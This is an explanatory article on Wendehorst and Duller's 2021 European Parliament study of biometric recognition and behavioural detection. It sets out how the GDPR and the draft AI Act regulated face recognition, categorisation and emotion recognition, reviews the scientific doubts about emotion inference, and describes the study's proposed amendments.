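# Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection: the 2021 European Parliament study by Wendehorst and Duller

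## The law on biometrics in 2021 and why Parliament commissioned the study

Christiane Wendehorst and Yannic Duller's *Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection* (2021) is a study of technologies that identify people, sort them into groups or infer their present condition from their bodies and behaviour. The 105-page study concentrates on current and future uses in public spaces. The European Parliament released it in August 2021, and a shorter briefing followed on 8 September, according to the legal news service JD Supra. Wendehorst and Duller use the term "biometric techniques" for all of these technologies, from the fingerprint reader on a phone to cameras that pick a wanted person out of a crowd and software that supposedly detects fear or fatigue. The term covers technologies that rely on technical processing of data about the human body, including the body in motion, as Digital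 Watch reports in *European Parliament publishes study on biometric profiling*.

Parliament's Policy Department for Citizens' Rights and Constitutional Affairs commissioned the study. Pingen notes in *Study on Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection* (2021) that the request came from the committees on legal affairs (JURI) and petitions (PETI), the second of which handles complaints and requests from the public. According to Parliament's short description, reprinted by IEU Monitoring, these techniques raise ethical questions of their own because people cannot change their biometric features as easily as a leaked password, and because the techniques tend to intrude into the body and "ultimately the human self".

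A study of this kind advises members of Parliament but does not bind them or state Parliament's position, and Parliament soon took a different position from this one. In October 2021, Parliament backed a ban on facial recognition in law enforcement, as Inside Privacy reported in *European Parliament Votes in Favor of Banning the Use of Facial Recognition*. In a presentation described by the University of Vienna, Wendehorst argued for restricting and further regulating biometric techniques without a ban. Parliament's vote had no legislative force either. The European Commission had three months to announce a proposal or explain why it would not make one.

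Wendehorst is a professor of private law at the University of Vienna. In 2018 and 2019 she co-chaired the German government's Data Ethics Commission, which recommended stricter rules for algorithmic systems that could do more harm, an approach similar to the risk tiers of the later AI Act. Duller was a legal researcher at the same university.

### How a biometric system recognises a person

Biometric recognition automatically measures a characteristic of a living person to distinguish them from others, according to *Basic operating principle of biometric procedures*, a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). AlgorithmWatch's *Show Your Face and AI Tells Who You Are* gives the face, voice, gait and iris pattern as examples of such characteristics.

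In face recognition, a camera captures an image, and software locates the face in it and corrects for size and angle. A program, now usually a neural network trained on many faces, then turns the image into a list of numbers called a template. This step is known as feature extraction. The program's designers have trained it so that two pictures of the same person yield similar templates and pictures of different people yield dissimilar ones. During enrolment, the operator stores a person's template, usually with a name or case number.

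When a camera later captures a face, the system extracts a new list of numbers and compares it with the stored one. The two lists are never identical, because light, age and expression change from picture to picture, so the comparison produces a matching score that measures how similar they are. The operator chooses a threshold, and any score above it counts as a match. No threshold eliminates all errors, because raising it reduces false matches with strangers but makes the system miss more of the people it should recognise.

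In verification (also called authentication), a biometric system checks one person against one template, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. In identification, it searches a whole database to find out who somebody is. Face and voice recognition suit searches at a distance because they can run unobtrusively on existing surveillance cameras and telephone lines, according to a UK Government guide. People don't have to touch a reader or even know that a search is under way.

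Searching a crowd produces many more errors than checking one person, as an example with invented figures shows. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 10,000 comparisons, a stranger who picks up a phone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of unlocking it. In a railway station with 50,000 passengers a day, the same software might compare each passenger with a watch list of 1,000 wanted people. The chance that an innocent passenger sets off at least one alert is then 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5 per cent, which amounts to some 4,760 innocent people a day. If ten wanted people also pass and the system recognises nine of them, about one in 530 of the people flagged is actually wanted.

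A stricter threshold of one false match per million comparisons reduces the number of innocent people flagged to about 50 a day, but the system also misses more of the ten people it is looking for. Real comparisons are less independent than in this calculation, and errors tend to be more common with poor images and some groups of people. False alerts still increase with the size of the crowd and the length of the list, and good software only slows the increase.

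### What the GDPR treated as biometric data

*Biometrics* (2021), a report by the French Defender of Rights, the country's equality and civil rights ombudsman, treats recognising people and assessing them as products of one process. An image of a face, for example, can be used to identify someone or to guess their age, sex or mood. European law in 2021 distinguished between these two uses, and most of the legal problems that Wendehorst and Duller dealt with arise from that distinction.

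The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Its Article 4(14), which Sumer, Menendez and colleagues quote in *Mapping the EU biometric data landscape*, defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm the unique identification of that natural person". A template extracted from an ordinary photograph meets this definition, but the photograph itself does not. Article 9 forbids processing biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Police forces come under the Law Enforcement Directive, which uses the same definition.

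The definition therefore depends on unique identification. According to datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*, a Swiss digest of European guidance on video surveillance, a shop camera that registers customers' age or sex to choose an advertisement does not process biometric data in this sense so long as it cannot identify them. It does if the shop stores a template to recognise a particular customer. By the same reasoning, a camera used to infer mood may fall outside the definition, although the person filmed might well find this more intrusive than being asked for their name.

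Other parts of the GDPR fill some of this gap. Article 9 also protects data that reveal ethnic origin, health or political opinions, so a system that infers any of these may need an exception. The list does not include age or passing moods. The ordinary duties, such as having a legal basis and informing people, still apply to any processing of personal data, but in 2021 there was disagreement over whether some systems processed personal data at all. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, describe an audience-measuring system from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute. Its developers maintained that it handled no personal data, relying on an unpublished assessment by the Bavarian data protection authority. Other authorities, national courts and legal scholars took the opposite view of such systems.

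### The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021

By spring 2021, facial recognition in public places was one of the most contentious subjects in European technology policy. A leaked draft of the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI had included a moratorium on it, which the published version dropped. In January 2021, Parliament adopted a report asking for a legal framework for AI and for the use of face recognition in surveillance, by 364 votes to 274 with 52 abstentions, according to Biometric Update's *New European Parliament guidelines for AI and facial recognition invite moratorium consideration*. On the eve of the Commission's proposal, forty members called for an outright ban on biometrics in public spaces, as Biometric Update reported in *EU restricts law enforcement use of public biometrics with new AI rules*. European Law Blog's *Pre-Market Requirements, Prior Authorisation and Lex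 Specialis* (2021) describes a split between campaigners and Green politicians who wanted to keep the technology out of public spaces altogether and others who considered it useful for public security if subject to strict safeguards.

The Commission, which alone can propose EU legislation, published its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) presents the draft partly as a response to Parliament's requests for legislation on the ethics of AI. Wendehorst and Duller therefore had a specific proposal to examine. According to Pingen, their task was to analyse the different types of biometric technique and draw conclusions for EU law, which led them to consider whether existing and proposed legislation dealt adequately with the ethical and fundamental-rights problems. They judged the draft a step in the right direction but found that it handled those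 problems inconsistently.

The draft AI Act sorted AI systems by risk. *AI Act proposal* (Gross, 2021), slides that the Commission official Kilian Gross showed to national governments that September, sets out which risk categories biometric systems fell into.

| Use | Treatment in the April 2021 draft |
|---|---|
| Live remote identification by police in publicly accessible places | Ban on use, with three exceptions |
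| All other remote identification, live or from recordings | High risk: legal if the system meets technical requirements and passes an assessment beforehand |
| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Legal, with a duty to inform the people exposed |
| Verification, such as unlocking a phone | No restrictions |

The ban applied only to systems that were used for law enforcement, identified people rather than verifying a claimed identity, worked at a distance, did so in "real time" (without significant delay), and operated in places physically open to the public. Stadiums and shopping malls counted as such places, but online video streams did not. Gross justified the special treatment of live systems on the grounds that they create a constant feeling of surveillance and take effect immediately, leaving little opportunity to check or correct a result.

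Police could still use live identification to search for specific victims of crime, including missing children; to counter a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack; and to find suspects in offences on the European Arrest Warrant list that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. *Rules on biometrics in the AI proposal*, a European Commission slide presentation, lists the procedural conditions. Each member state could choose whether to permit such use, and had to pass a national law to do so. A judge or an independent administrative authority had to approve each use in advance, or afterwards in urgent cases, and two experts had to confirm every match.

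How much protection these safeguards offered depended heavily on the meaning of "each use", which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius observe the draft left open. A single authorisation might cover one search for one child, or it might cover everyone on a list of missing children, much as some intelligence warrants cover a whole theme. The draft did not require states to publish how many authorisations they issued, so outsiders would have had trouble finding out which reading was being applied. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also worry that a city must install cameras and software capable of finding anybody before it can search for a kidnapped child by live facial recognition, and that this equipment remains after the search.

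The ban also did not cover police searches of recorded footage, such as those after the G20 summit in Hamburg. *Remote biometric identification*, a guide from the digital rights network EDRi, describes these retrospective searches as far more common than live ones. European firms could still sell abroad the systems that police at home could not use. For private operators, which the ban also did not cover, the Commission pointed to the GDPR. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius agree that the GDPR sets a high bar: without a national law permitting the system, the operator needs valid consent from every person scanned, which is practically impossible to get. Yet private operators could evidently use such systems where national rules and regulators allowed it. One of Gross's examples is the Danish football club Brøndby, which has scanned faces outside its stadium since July 2019 to keep out banned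 supporters. The Danish data protection authority had approved this, subject to safeguards such as keeping the system off the internet.

These excluded uses of remote identification fell into the high-risk tier. Developers had to meet standards for training data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, and to build their systems so that two people could check each match before anyone acted on it. In the hypothetical railway station above, two people would have to review several thousand false alerts a day, which would tempt any operator to raise the threshold or hurry the checks. An outside certification body had to examine remote identification systems before sale, but once official technical standards existed, a developer that followed them could assess its own systems instead. The Commission hoped to have the standards ready before the Act applied, so Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius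 thought an outside body might never be needed.

### The duty to inform and the objection to it

The draft set much lighter requirements for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. It defined emotion recognition systems as those that infer emotions or intentions, and categorisation systems as those that assign people to groups such as sex, age, ethnic origin or sexual or political orientation. Anyone using such a system had to tell the people exposed to it, and a shop or an advertiser had no further duty. Police were exempt from this duty for categorisation that the law permitted for fighting crime. The tiers could overlap, as the list of high-risk systems also included tools that police or migration authorities use to detect a person's emotional state.

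Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, whose analysis first appeared in July 2021, could not see what this duty added. The GDPR already obliges anyone who processes personal data to inform the people concerned, and the data protection authorities already expected signs next to cameras. They suggest that the Commission may have had in mind systems that process no personal data, but the draft's wording rules this out. It defined emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems as working "on the basis of their biometric data" and took its definition of biometric data from the GDPR, which requires the data to be personal and to permit unique identification. Read literally, the duty applied where people already had a right to information, but not where a camera system inferred the mood of someone it could not identify. Sumer and colleagues likewise found the status of data from emotion recognition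 and categorisation uncertain under the proposal. Wendehorst and Duller recommended separating both definitions from the GDPR's concept of biometric data.

In the same article, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius object more fundamentally that a transparency rule treats secrecy as the main problem with emotion recognition. They argue that this risks legitimising a practice with little or no scientific basis and potentially unjust consequences. They cite a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who concluded that one cannot confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, but many commercial systems are designed as if they did not. Telling job applicants that such a system is in use does little to help those it wrongly rates as hostile.

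This evidence concerns only the inference of emotions from facial movements. It has little bearing on estimating age or detecting a driver's drowsiness, where the measurement may be sound and any objection has to rest on intrusion or discrimination. The duty to inform would not have made an unlawful system lawful, because the draft left the GDPR in force. But a company that had put up a sign to inform people could fairly say it had done what the AI Act required, and the draft gave the Commission no power to tighten this part of the Act without new legislation.

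## How the study classifies biometric techniques and where it finds the harm

Wendehorst and Duller divide biometric techniques into three types according to what the operator wants to find out. Biometric identification establishes who someone is, biometric categorisation assigns people to groups by lasting traits, and biometric detection infers a person's present condition. HSD, a Dutch network of security organisations, reproduces long passages of their ethical analysis on its page *Ethical aspects of biometric identification, categorisation and detection* without naming the study. The page's wording closely matches Pingen's summary of the study.

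A hospital uses identification when it finds out who an unconscious patient is so that it can retrieve the right medical records. Airport security systems that allocate passengers to risk groups use categorisation, as do tools that assess job applicants. Detection covers conditions such as fear, fatigue, illness and the intention to commit a crime. One airport camera could be used for all three, by comparing a traveller's face with a watch list, estimating her age and checking for signs of fear. Operators often use a detected condition to assign people to a category, so a traveller who looks afraid may be placed in the high-risk group.

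*Biometric Recognition* (Muller, 2023), a policy brief for the Dutch organisation ALLAI, classifies the techniques differently. It treats verification as a separate purpose and groups personality, emotions and intentions under "biometric assessment". Wendehorst and Duller separate lasting traits such as personality from passing states such as anger. This distinction is useful because a wrong guess about someone's character can stay on file for years, whereas one about their mood may soon stop mattering.

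### New sensors, and weak and soft biometrics

Better sensors can now capture new types of bodily signal, according to HSD's *Future trends and developments in the field of biometric techniques*, which also appears to reprint the study. In a later example, Du and colleagues placed a film 40 nanometres thick over the cheekbone to record electrical signals from the facial muscles. *Deep-Learning-Based Analysis of Electronic Skin Sensing Data* reports that a neural network sorted these signals into positive, negative and neutral emotions with 93 per cent accuracy. The wearers were reacting to visual material chosen by the researchers, which is a much easier setting than a busy street, and nobody could put such a film on a passer-by without their noticing.

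Wendehorst and Duller also include brain-computer interfaces, devices that record brain activity and translate it into instructions for a machine. The Council of the EU's *From vision to reality* (2024) gives the example of moving a cursor by thought. Electrodes on the scalp pick up weaker and noisier signals than implants do, but they need no surgery.

The study also describes a trend towards using "weak" and "soft" biometrics alongside "strong" ones, which is opening the way for mass use of the technology, according to Biometric Update's *EU studies ethics of biometrics in public spaces*. Strong biometrics, such as fingerprints and faces, identify a person reliably. Soft biometrics, such as age or sex, only describe someone. Biometric Update explains "weak" as "not protected by cryptography", but this looks like a mistake, because encryption protects stored data, and an operator can encrypt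 a record of someone's gait as easily as a fingerprint. In the passages HSD reprinted, Wendehorst and Duller connect the term "strong" with the fact that people cannot normally change these identifiers, and do not mention cryptography. Engineers use "weak" for traits such as gait or arm swing, which distinguish people less reliably.

Weak traits can also come from how people handle objects. *Behavioural Biometrics*, a briefing from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists driving style and hand pressure on a device among the traits that systems use to recognise people.

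Several weak or soft traits together can narrow a search considerably. Suppose a camera system detects only three things about a passer-by: a gait found in one person in 50, a height found in one in ten and an apparent age found in one in eight. If these traits were independent, one person in 4,000 would have all three, or 25 people in a city of 100,000. The time and place of a daily commute might then be enough to single out one of them. Real traits are correlated, since height affects gait, so the search would narrow more slowly. Still, a system that stores only descriptions can come close to identifying people.

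Demand for biometrics is also growing. Private companies have become interested in large-scale applications that only law enforcement used before, according to HSD, while governments use biometrics at borders, in health care and potentially in weapons. The EU's Entry/Exit System, adopted in 2017, registers the fingerprints and faces of visitors from outside the Union.

### Identification and the stored template

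Wendehorst and Duller argue that the main ethical issue in identification is enrolment, when a person's biometric features are captured and stored as a template. According to HSD's reprint, anyone who later obtains the template can recognise that person anywhere in the world and potentially for any purpose. The person cannot change their face to prevent this. Wendehorst and Duller also object to enrolment on grounds of dignity. The features are part of a person's body, so turning them into data interferes with autonomy even if nobody misuses the template. Enrolment may continue after the first capture because some systems refine their templates while in use.

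A stolen template is dangerous, but how dangerous depends on the thief's equipment. Templates from one company's software often do not work with another's, and the thief also needs cameras or pictures to search. An ordinary named photograph is easier to reuse because anyone can turn it into a new template. The problem therefore extends beyond people enrolled in official databases, since many people have published such photographs themselves.

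The other problems with identification in public places come from large-scale surveillance, and Wendehorst and Duller compare them to the problems of tracking people through their mobile phones. How serious they are depends on the purpose, place and scale of the search, whether people know about it, and what follows a match. An arrest is worse than a request to see a ticket, and worse still if a court treats a high matching score as strong evidence and the suspect has no way to show that it is wrong. An operator that keeps the results can use them to build a record of everyone's movements.

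Wendehorst and Duller treat discrimination in identification mostly as a defect of particular systems. Face recognition should not be less accurate for people of colour, and where it is, users have to account for this when deciding how to react to a match and how much weight to give it as evidence. The advice is sensible, but it relies on police officers knowing each group's error rates and acting on them under time pressure.

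### Categorisation and the example of wrinkles

Categorisation can go wrong even when the measurements are perfect. An employer who screens applicants by voice has to decide what counts as a "confident" voice, assume that confident people do better work, and choose what happens to those who score badly. Wendehorst and Duller see the main ethical issue in these choices, which can lead to discrimination, stigma and unfounded conclusions. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote a warning that reading character from facial structure risks a return to phrenology, the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the skull.

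The risk to fundamental rights grows with the sensitivity of the data and the conclusions drawn from it, and with the severity of the consequences, especially if they are irreversible. Human oversight can reduce the risk, and so can telling people that a system has categorised them and letting them challenge the result. None of these factors is specific to biometrics, and Wendehorst and Duller conclude that the risk comes mainly from standardised profiling and scoring.

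They illustrate this with a system that infers a person's age from facial wrinkles rather than from a shopping history. A company that wants to sell overpriced investments to people over 70 could install a camera that estimates the age of passers-by, or buy records of who orders hearing-aid batteries. Either method would identify older people, and those who lost their savings would lose the same amount. A rule against the camera alone would leave the company free to use the shopping records. According to HSD, the use of the body "adds some ethical relevance", because people cannot easily change their biometric traits, but is not the decisive factor.

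Wendehorst and Duller suggest that biometric inferences may matter more ethically than biometric techniques. A biometric inference is a conclusion about someone's lasting physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, whatever data it comes from. For example, an insurer that guesses from a customer's purchases that they have a chronic illness draws a biometric inference without measuring their body.

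The boundary between bodily and other data is also unclear in practice. ENISA includes patterns of credit card use among behavioural biometrics because banks use them to detect fraud. Part of a person's shopping history would then count as biometric data. A report on inferential biometrics by the Tony Blair Institute leaves out behavioural data that are not directly associated with the body. But it covers the polygraph, which measures blood pressure and similar signals to judge whether someone is lying but could not be used to identify them.

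A dispute over facial age estimation shows that such classifications can reveal little about harm. *Position* (2026), a paper whose full title includes the claim that age estimation models do not process biometric data, compares the GDPR, where the test is whether data can identify someone, with an Illinois law, where the test is whether software extracts facial geometry. The same age check could fall under one law and outside the other, but an adult whom the software misclassifies as a child loses access to the same website either way.

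### Detection and the proposal for neuro-rights

Biometric detection can reveal things that people have not chosen to disclose and may not know themselves. Wendehorst and Duller therefore identify intrusion as its main ethical issue. In one US experiment, researchers looked for signs of depression in people's social media photographs, partly by using facial recognition and analysing the pictures' colours. A correct result might help someone seek treatment, but it might also distress them or attract an advertiser looking for vulnerable customers.

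As with categorisation, Wendehorst and Duller attribute most of the problems to detecting a condition such as depression at all, whether from the body or from browsing records. They add that detection from the body may have a special ethical dimension because people have little control over their bodily signals, many of which are subconscious.

Wendehorst and Duller say regulators should pay particular attention to systems that detect emotions, thoughts and intentions, and they raise the possibility of new "neuro-rights", such as rights to mental privacy and mental integrity. ESMH's *Neurorights* (2024), from the European Parliament's science media hub, describes neurorights as principles of freedom concerning a person's "cerebral and mental domain". The idea was already circulating in European politics when the study appeared. In *The brain-computer interface*, a report for the Parliamentary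 Assembly of the Council of Europe, Becht (2020) argued that access to the neural processes beneath conscious thought reaches a level of the self that nobody can consciously conceal or filter.

Privacy and personal integrity are already fundamental rights in Europe, so whether this requires new rights is a separate question. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* addresses that question by examining how much protection ordinary legislation provides. A new right would make the most difference where existing law protects only data that identify someone, because a device can expose a person's thought without identifying the person.

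### What the body adds

According to Digital Watch, the study's central finding is that most ethical issues arise from using biometric data, not from collecting them. This fits categorisation and detection better than identification, where the main issue specific to biometrics is the collection and storage of templates. The University of Vienna reports that Wendehorst named data collection as a possible concern in her presentation, alongside mass surveillance, abuse and irresponsible decisions. The finding is also a count of issues and does not measure how serious they are, so even if five of six problems were common to all forms of surveillance, the sixth might still do the most damage.

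The permanence of the body matters most for identification. Someone who objects to phone tracking can leave the phone at home, at some inconvenience, but has no such option with their face. Covering it works only where this is legal and socially accepted, and does not hide a person's gait. This is a strong reason for special rules on who may create templates and how long they may keep them.

Permanence explains much less about detection, because fear and fatigue are temporary. The body matters here because people have so little control over it. A shopper can pay in cash to keep a purchase private but cannot decide to slow their pulse. This difference is one of degree, because few people know what their browsing reveals about them or manage to browse without revealing anything.

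The case for special rules is weakest for categorisation. Age is permanent in the sense that nobody can choose it, but this is true whether a company infers it from wrinkles or from receipts. The advantage of a camera for the company is that it can assess every passer-by, including people who have never bought anything from the company. This supports limits on cameras in public spaces, but rules against exploiting older customers need to apply to any source of data.

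### Whether emotion recognition works, and why failure can still harm

The concern about mental privacy assumes that machines can find out what people feel or intend. Emilio Mordini, a psychiatrist and philosopher, disputed this at a biometrics seminar in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *EAB seminar plays down EU parliament's biometrics ethics concerns*. He was responding to concerns in Parliament and did not address Wendehorst and Duller's study by name. He argued that AI cannot read minds and never will. Machines have access only to the measurable sequence of events, he said, whereas human conflicts often depend on a sense of timing, as in a standoff between three gunmen. He thought AI could predict the behaviour of groups reasonably well, and recommended paying much more attention to categorisation.

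Mordini's argument is about predicting what an individual will do next, so it does not rule out a camera detecting a tired driver. His analogy with a gunfight is also not enough to support a claim about what AI will never do. His recommendation is more persuasive and is compatible with Wendehorst and Duller's analysis. Companies and border guards mostly want to sort people, and claiming to read their emotions is one way to do it.

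Muller agrees that the technology does not work but wants it banned, with exceptions for uses that have a sound scientific benefit. She finds no sound evidence that anyone can accurately read inner emotions from a face, gait, heart rate, voice or temperature. She argues that AI can at most recognise how one person would interpret another's expression.

Testing this claim requires separating two steps, measuring a facial movement and inferring a feeling from it. Software has had mixed success at measuring movements. *More than just smiling*, a study of positive emotions, compared the commercial program FaceReader with trained human coders on 25 facial movements. Only ten reached the study's threshold on a score that falls when the program misses a movement or reports one that is absent. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* cites other validation studies in which such programs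 agreed well enough with human coders, but it still declines to infer people's feelings directly from their faces.

The inference is the harder step. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, a recent review, notes that researchers usually validate pictures of expressions by asking people to label them, so a face that most people call angry enters the database as an angry face. The review finds little evidence that these labelled expressions predict the person's behaviour, and reports that they do not seem closely related to their physiological responses.

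A program trained on such pictures can therefore score well by reproducing observers' opinions. *EmoNet-Face* (2025) reports consistently high agreement between its models and human annotators, but cautions that this does not necessarily mean the models understand emotions. Even its expert annotators often disagreed about subtle expressions. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt an emotion recogniser from an interactive art installation and improved its accuracy, reliability and fairness between demographic groups until it met the criteria of an assessment catalogue. A system can pass such tests and still be wrong about what people feel if the labels are wrong in the same way for every group.

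Some evidence supports recognising emotions from faces. Research cited in *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* found that slight changes in facial muscle activity vary with emotional processing even when no expression is visible. But a correlation in experiments is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular traveller is dangerous, and measuring brain activity does not solve this problem. *See the Emotion* (2026) turns brain signals into simple cartoon faces, which its developers describe as hypotheses rather than direct readings of experience.

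Unreliable systems can do harm because people act on their results. Automated lie detectors do no better than guessing, according to the studies cited in HSD's passage on border security. Suppose ten of 1,000 travellers are lying, and such a tool flags half of the 1,000 at random. On average, it flags five liars and 495 honest people. Liars make up 1 per cent of those flagged, the same as among all the travellers, so the guards have learned nothing and have 495 honest people to question. No such system was operating at the EU's borders when the study appeared, but the EU had put significant research funding into one called iBorderCtrl.

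Governments sometimes use these methods without evidence that they work. The US Transportation Security Administration began a programme in 2007 to spot terrorists from their expressions and behaviour. A government audit in 2013 found that the agency had not established a scientific basis for the programme, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers say emotion detection based on biometric facial recognition not reliable*.

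Errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. According to *Remembering past emotions*, software may mistake folds and wrinkles for signs of emotion, so it may classify an older person as frowning at every checkpoint. Such errors are hard to contest. If a face recognition system confuses someone with a burglar, that person can produce an identity card or an alibi, but a job applicant rated as hostile has no document to prove otherwise.

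The harm done by a lie detector that is no better than chance is closer to a false accusation than to a breach of mental privacy, because the detector does not reveal anyone's thoughts. A more accurate detector would produce fewer false accusations but would intrude on what people are thinking. Wendehorst and Duller's concern about mental privacy therefore becomes more pressing as the technology improves, while the objections to surveillance and unfair decisions already apply to systems that do not work.

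## The study's proposals for the AI Act and the case for a ban instead

Wendehorst and Duller accepted the draft AI Act's classification of AI systems by risk and wrote amendments, which JD Supra's *European Parliament publishes briefing* summarises in the most detail. The amendments would have widened the definition of a biometric system, lengthened the list of prohibited practices and set conditions for most other uses. Supporters of a ban doubted that conditions could protect people in public places.

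### New definitions

The draft included a duty to inform people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, but tied it to the GDPR's narrow concept of biometric data. *Will new definitions of emotion recognition and biometric data hamper the objectives* (2021), a conference paper, concludes that the duty therefore did not apply in most cases of emotion recognition. For example, a camera system in a shop window can estimate whether passers-by look pleased without identifying them.

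Wendehorst and Duller wanted to base the definitions of both on the wider category of "biometrics-based data" instead, which covers data about the body and behaviour whether or not they can identify anyone. The camera in the shop window would then count as an emotion recognition system. Supporters of a ban also needed this amendment, because a ban on emotion recognition under the old definition would have missed most of it. The digital rights group Access Now put the inadequate definitions first in its *Submission to the European Commission's Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), ahead of its requests for more prohibitions.

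*Emerging Biometric Modalities and their Use* (2022) describes a similar gap in the GDPR itself. A games company might know a player by her username and analyse her movements in a virtual-reality headset to judge her reaction speed and temperament. Because the company analyses her movements only to classify her, Article 9's protection for biometric data does not apply, although the company ends up with a profile of a known person's body and behaviour. The new category would not have changed the GDPR, but it would have allowed the AI Act to regulate such a system.

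Wendehorst and Duller also wanted the Act to define "biometric inferences". Software that infers someone's mood from the wording of their emails would probably still fall outside both definitions, because the words are not measurements of the body and a mood is not a lasting characteristic.

### Additions to the prohibited list

Besides live identification by police, the draft Act prohibited some forms of manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and social scoring by public authorities, in which a government rates people's trustworthiness. None of these rules would have stopped a company from monitoring someone all day. Wendehorst and Duller wanted to prohibit total or comprehensive surveillance of people's private or work life, as well as infringements of mental privacy and integrity.

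Both prohibitions leave a lot to interpretation. "Comprehensive" could refer to the hours of the day, the number of sensors or how much of a person's life the operator can reconstruct. A ban on processing brain signals would need exceptions, for example for paralysed patients who use a machine to move a cursor by thought. In *The Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act from a consumer policy perspective*, her slides on a separate study for Austria's consumer affairs ministry, Wendehorst recommends prohibiting only "certain processing of brain data". AK EUROPA's *Trustworthy AI not without consumer protection*, a report on a webinar where she presented that study, omits "certain", which makes her demand sound much broader.

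The draft let the Commission extend the list of high-risk systems but not the list of prohibited practices, so prohibiting a new technique would have required new legislation. Wendehorst and Duller recommended that the Commission review and update the prohibitions periodically, possibly under Parliament's supervision. Access Now also asked for a way to update them. This would let the law respond faster to new sensors, but it might also let the Commission remove prohibitions. Parliament's supervision would offer some protection against removals, and would give elected politicians a say before the Commission made a company's main product illegal.

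### The restricted tier

The study's largest proposed change to the Act's structure was a new section on "restricted" practices, which would be legal only under specific conditions. According to JD Supra, this section would cover live remote biometric identification for law enforcement and other purposes, as well as other biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Wendehorst and Duller also raised the possibility of including live remote identification by non-biometric means, which could cover tracking people by their phones.

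The draft had no such middle level for emotion recognition. Eight days after the Commission published it, Wendehorst (2021), in *The Draft Artificial Intelligence Act*, called the risk-based approach "very positive" but noted that emotion recognition systems as such were subject only to the duty to inform. Moving them to the high-risk tier would have helped only in part, because that tier mainly regulates developers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, explained the problem in *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). The organisation using a facial recognition system is usually responsible for the data under the GDPR, but the draft's requirements for developers did not bind it. Developers can measure error rates and document training data,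 but they do not decide whether a supermarket points the camera at its customers.

Wendehorst and Duller's proposals would ban any practice on the prohibited list, however well the system worked. The restricted tier would set who may use a technique, for what purpose and with which safeguards, while the high-risk rules would govern how developers build and test the system. Both sets of rules could apply to the same system, so a face recognition system could pass every technical test and still be illegal to use in a supermarket.

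In her consumer study, Wendehorst compares the regime she recommends to Article 9 of the GDPR. Under that model, an operator must find an exception that permits its system before using it. The restricted tier is therefore closer to a ban with exceptions than its name suggests, and its strictness depends almost entirely on how broad the exceptions are.

### Decisions, inferences and consent

The new section would also contain a rule on decisions based on biometric techniques. The draft gave no rights to the people whom AI systems assess, an omission that the EDPB and EDPS call a "blind spot". Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It does not apply if a manager has a real say in the decision, even if the manager usually follows the software's score.

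Wendehorst's consumer study, which covers AI systems in general, gives more detail on what a rule on decisions might contain. It would extend Article 22 to decisions in which people are meaningfully involved, and give those affected an explanation of the main factors and their relative weight. A job applicant might learn that the "confidence" of her voice made up 40 per cent of her score, and could then challenge both the measurement and its relevance to the job.

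Wendehorst and Duller were more tentative about limits on biometric inferences, and JD Supra lists these limits only as a potential addition. Caution makes sense because the concept is broad. An online shop that guesses a customer's shoe size from earlier orders is inferring a lasting physical characteristic, and hardly anyone would want to forbid that. A workable limit would have to name the harmful inferences or uses, such as an insurer guessing that a customer is ill.

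The last group of recommendations concerns consent. Under the GDPR, people can withdraw their consent at any time, but by then a company may have passed their data on to others. Wendehorst and Duller proposed that either the GDPR or the AI Act provide for automated consent management. Suppose a fitness app shares a runner's pulse and gait with a coaching service and a research laboratory. When she withdraws her consent, the app would automatically notify both, and their systems would erase the data or take any other necessary action. She could also have an independent service manage her consent.

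The GDPR already requires a company that erases data to tell the recipients, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Automating this step would make that exception harder to invoke. It would do little for people in public places, since police do not rely on consent and passers-by have usually not given any. A withdrawal of consent can also reach the right records only if each recipient knows whose they are, which is difficult for systems that protect privacy by not identifying anyone.

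### Three hypothetical cases

Three hypothetical cases, which do not come from the study, illustrate how the tiers would apply.

If police scan the crowd outside a football stadium for a man wanted for murder, their search falls under one of the draft's exceptions, so they need a national law and a judge's approval. Wendehorst and Duller would move this use to the restricted tier, where the police might face much the same conditions. The difference is greater if the police search a recording the next day. The draft would treat this only as use of a high-risk system, whereas the restricted tier would limit when they may do it at all. The restricted tier would also limit a football club's scanning of supporters for its own purposes. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Regulatory divergences in the draft AI act* (2022) later examined the draft's different treatment of public authorities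 and companies, in biometrics and elsewhere.

Suppose a shopping centre installs receivers that pick up signals from visitors' phones and record which shops each phone passes. The draft's biometric rules do not apply, because the receivers detect a device rather than a body. If the centre links phones to names through its loyalty app, it can identify visitors live and at a distance. This would be a restricted practice if lawmakers adopted the suggestion to cover non-biometric identification. If the software inferred from a visitor's slow movement that she has a permanent difficulty walking, that would also be a biometric inference, even though no sensor had measured her gait.

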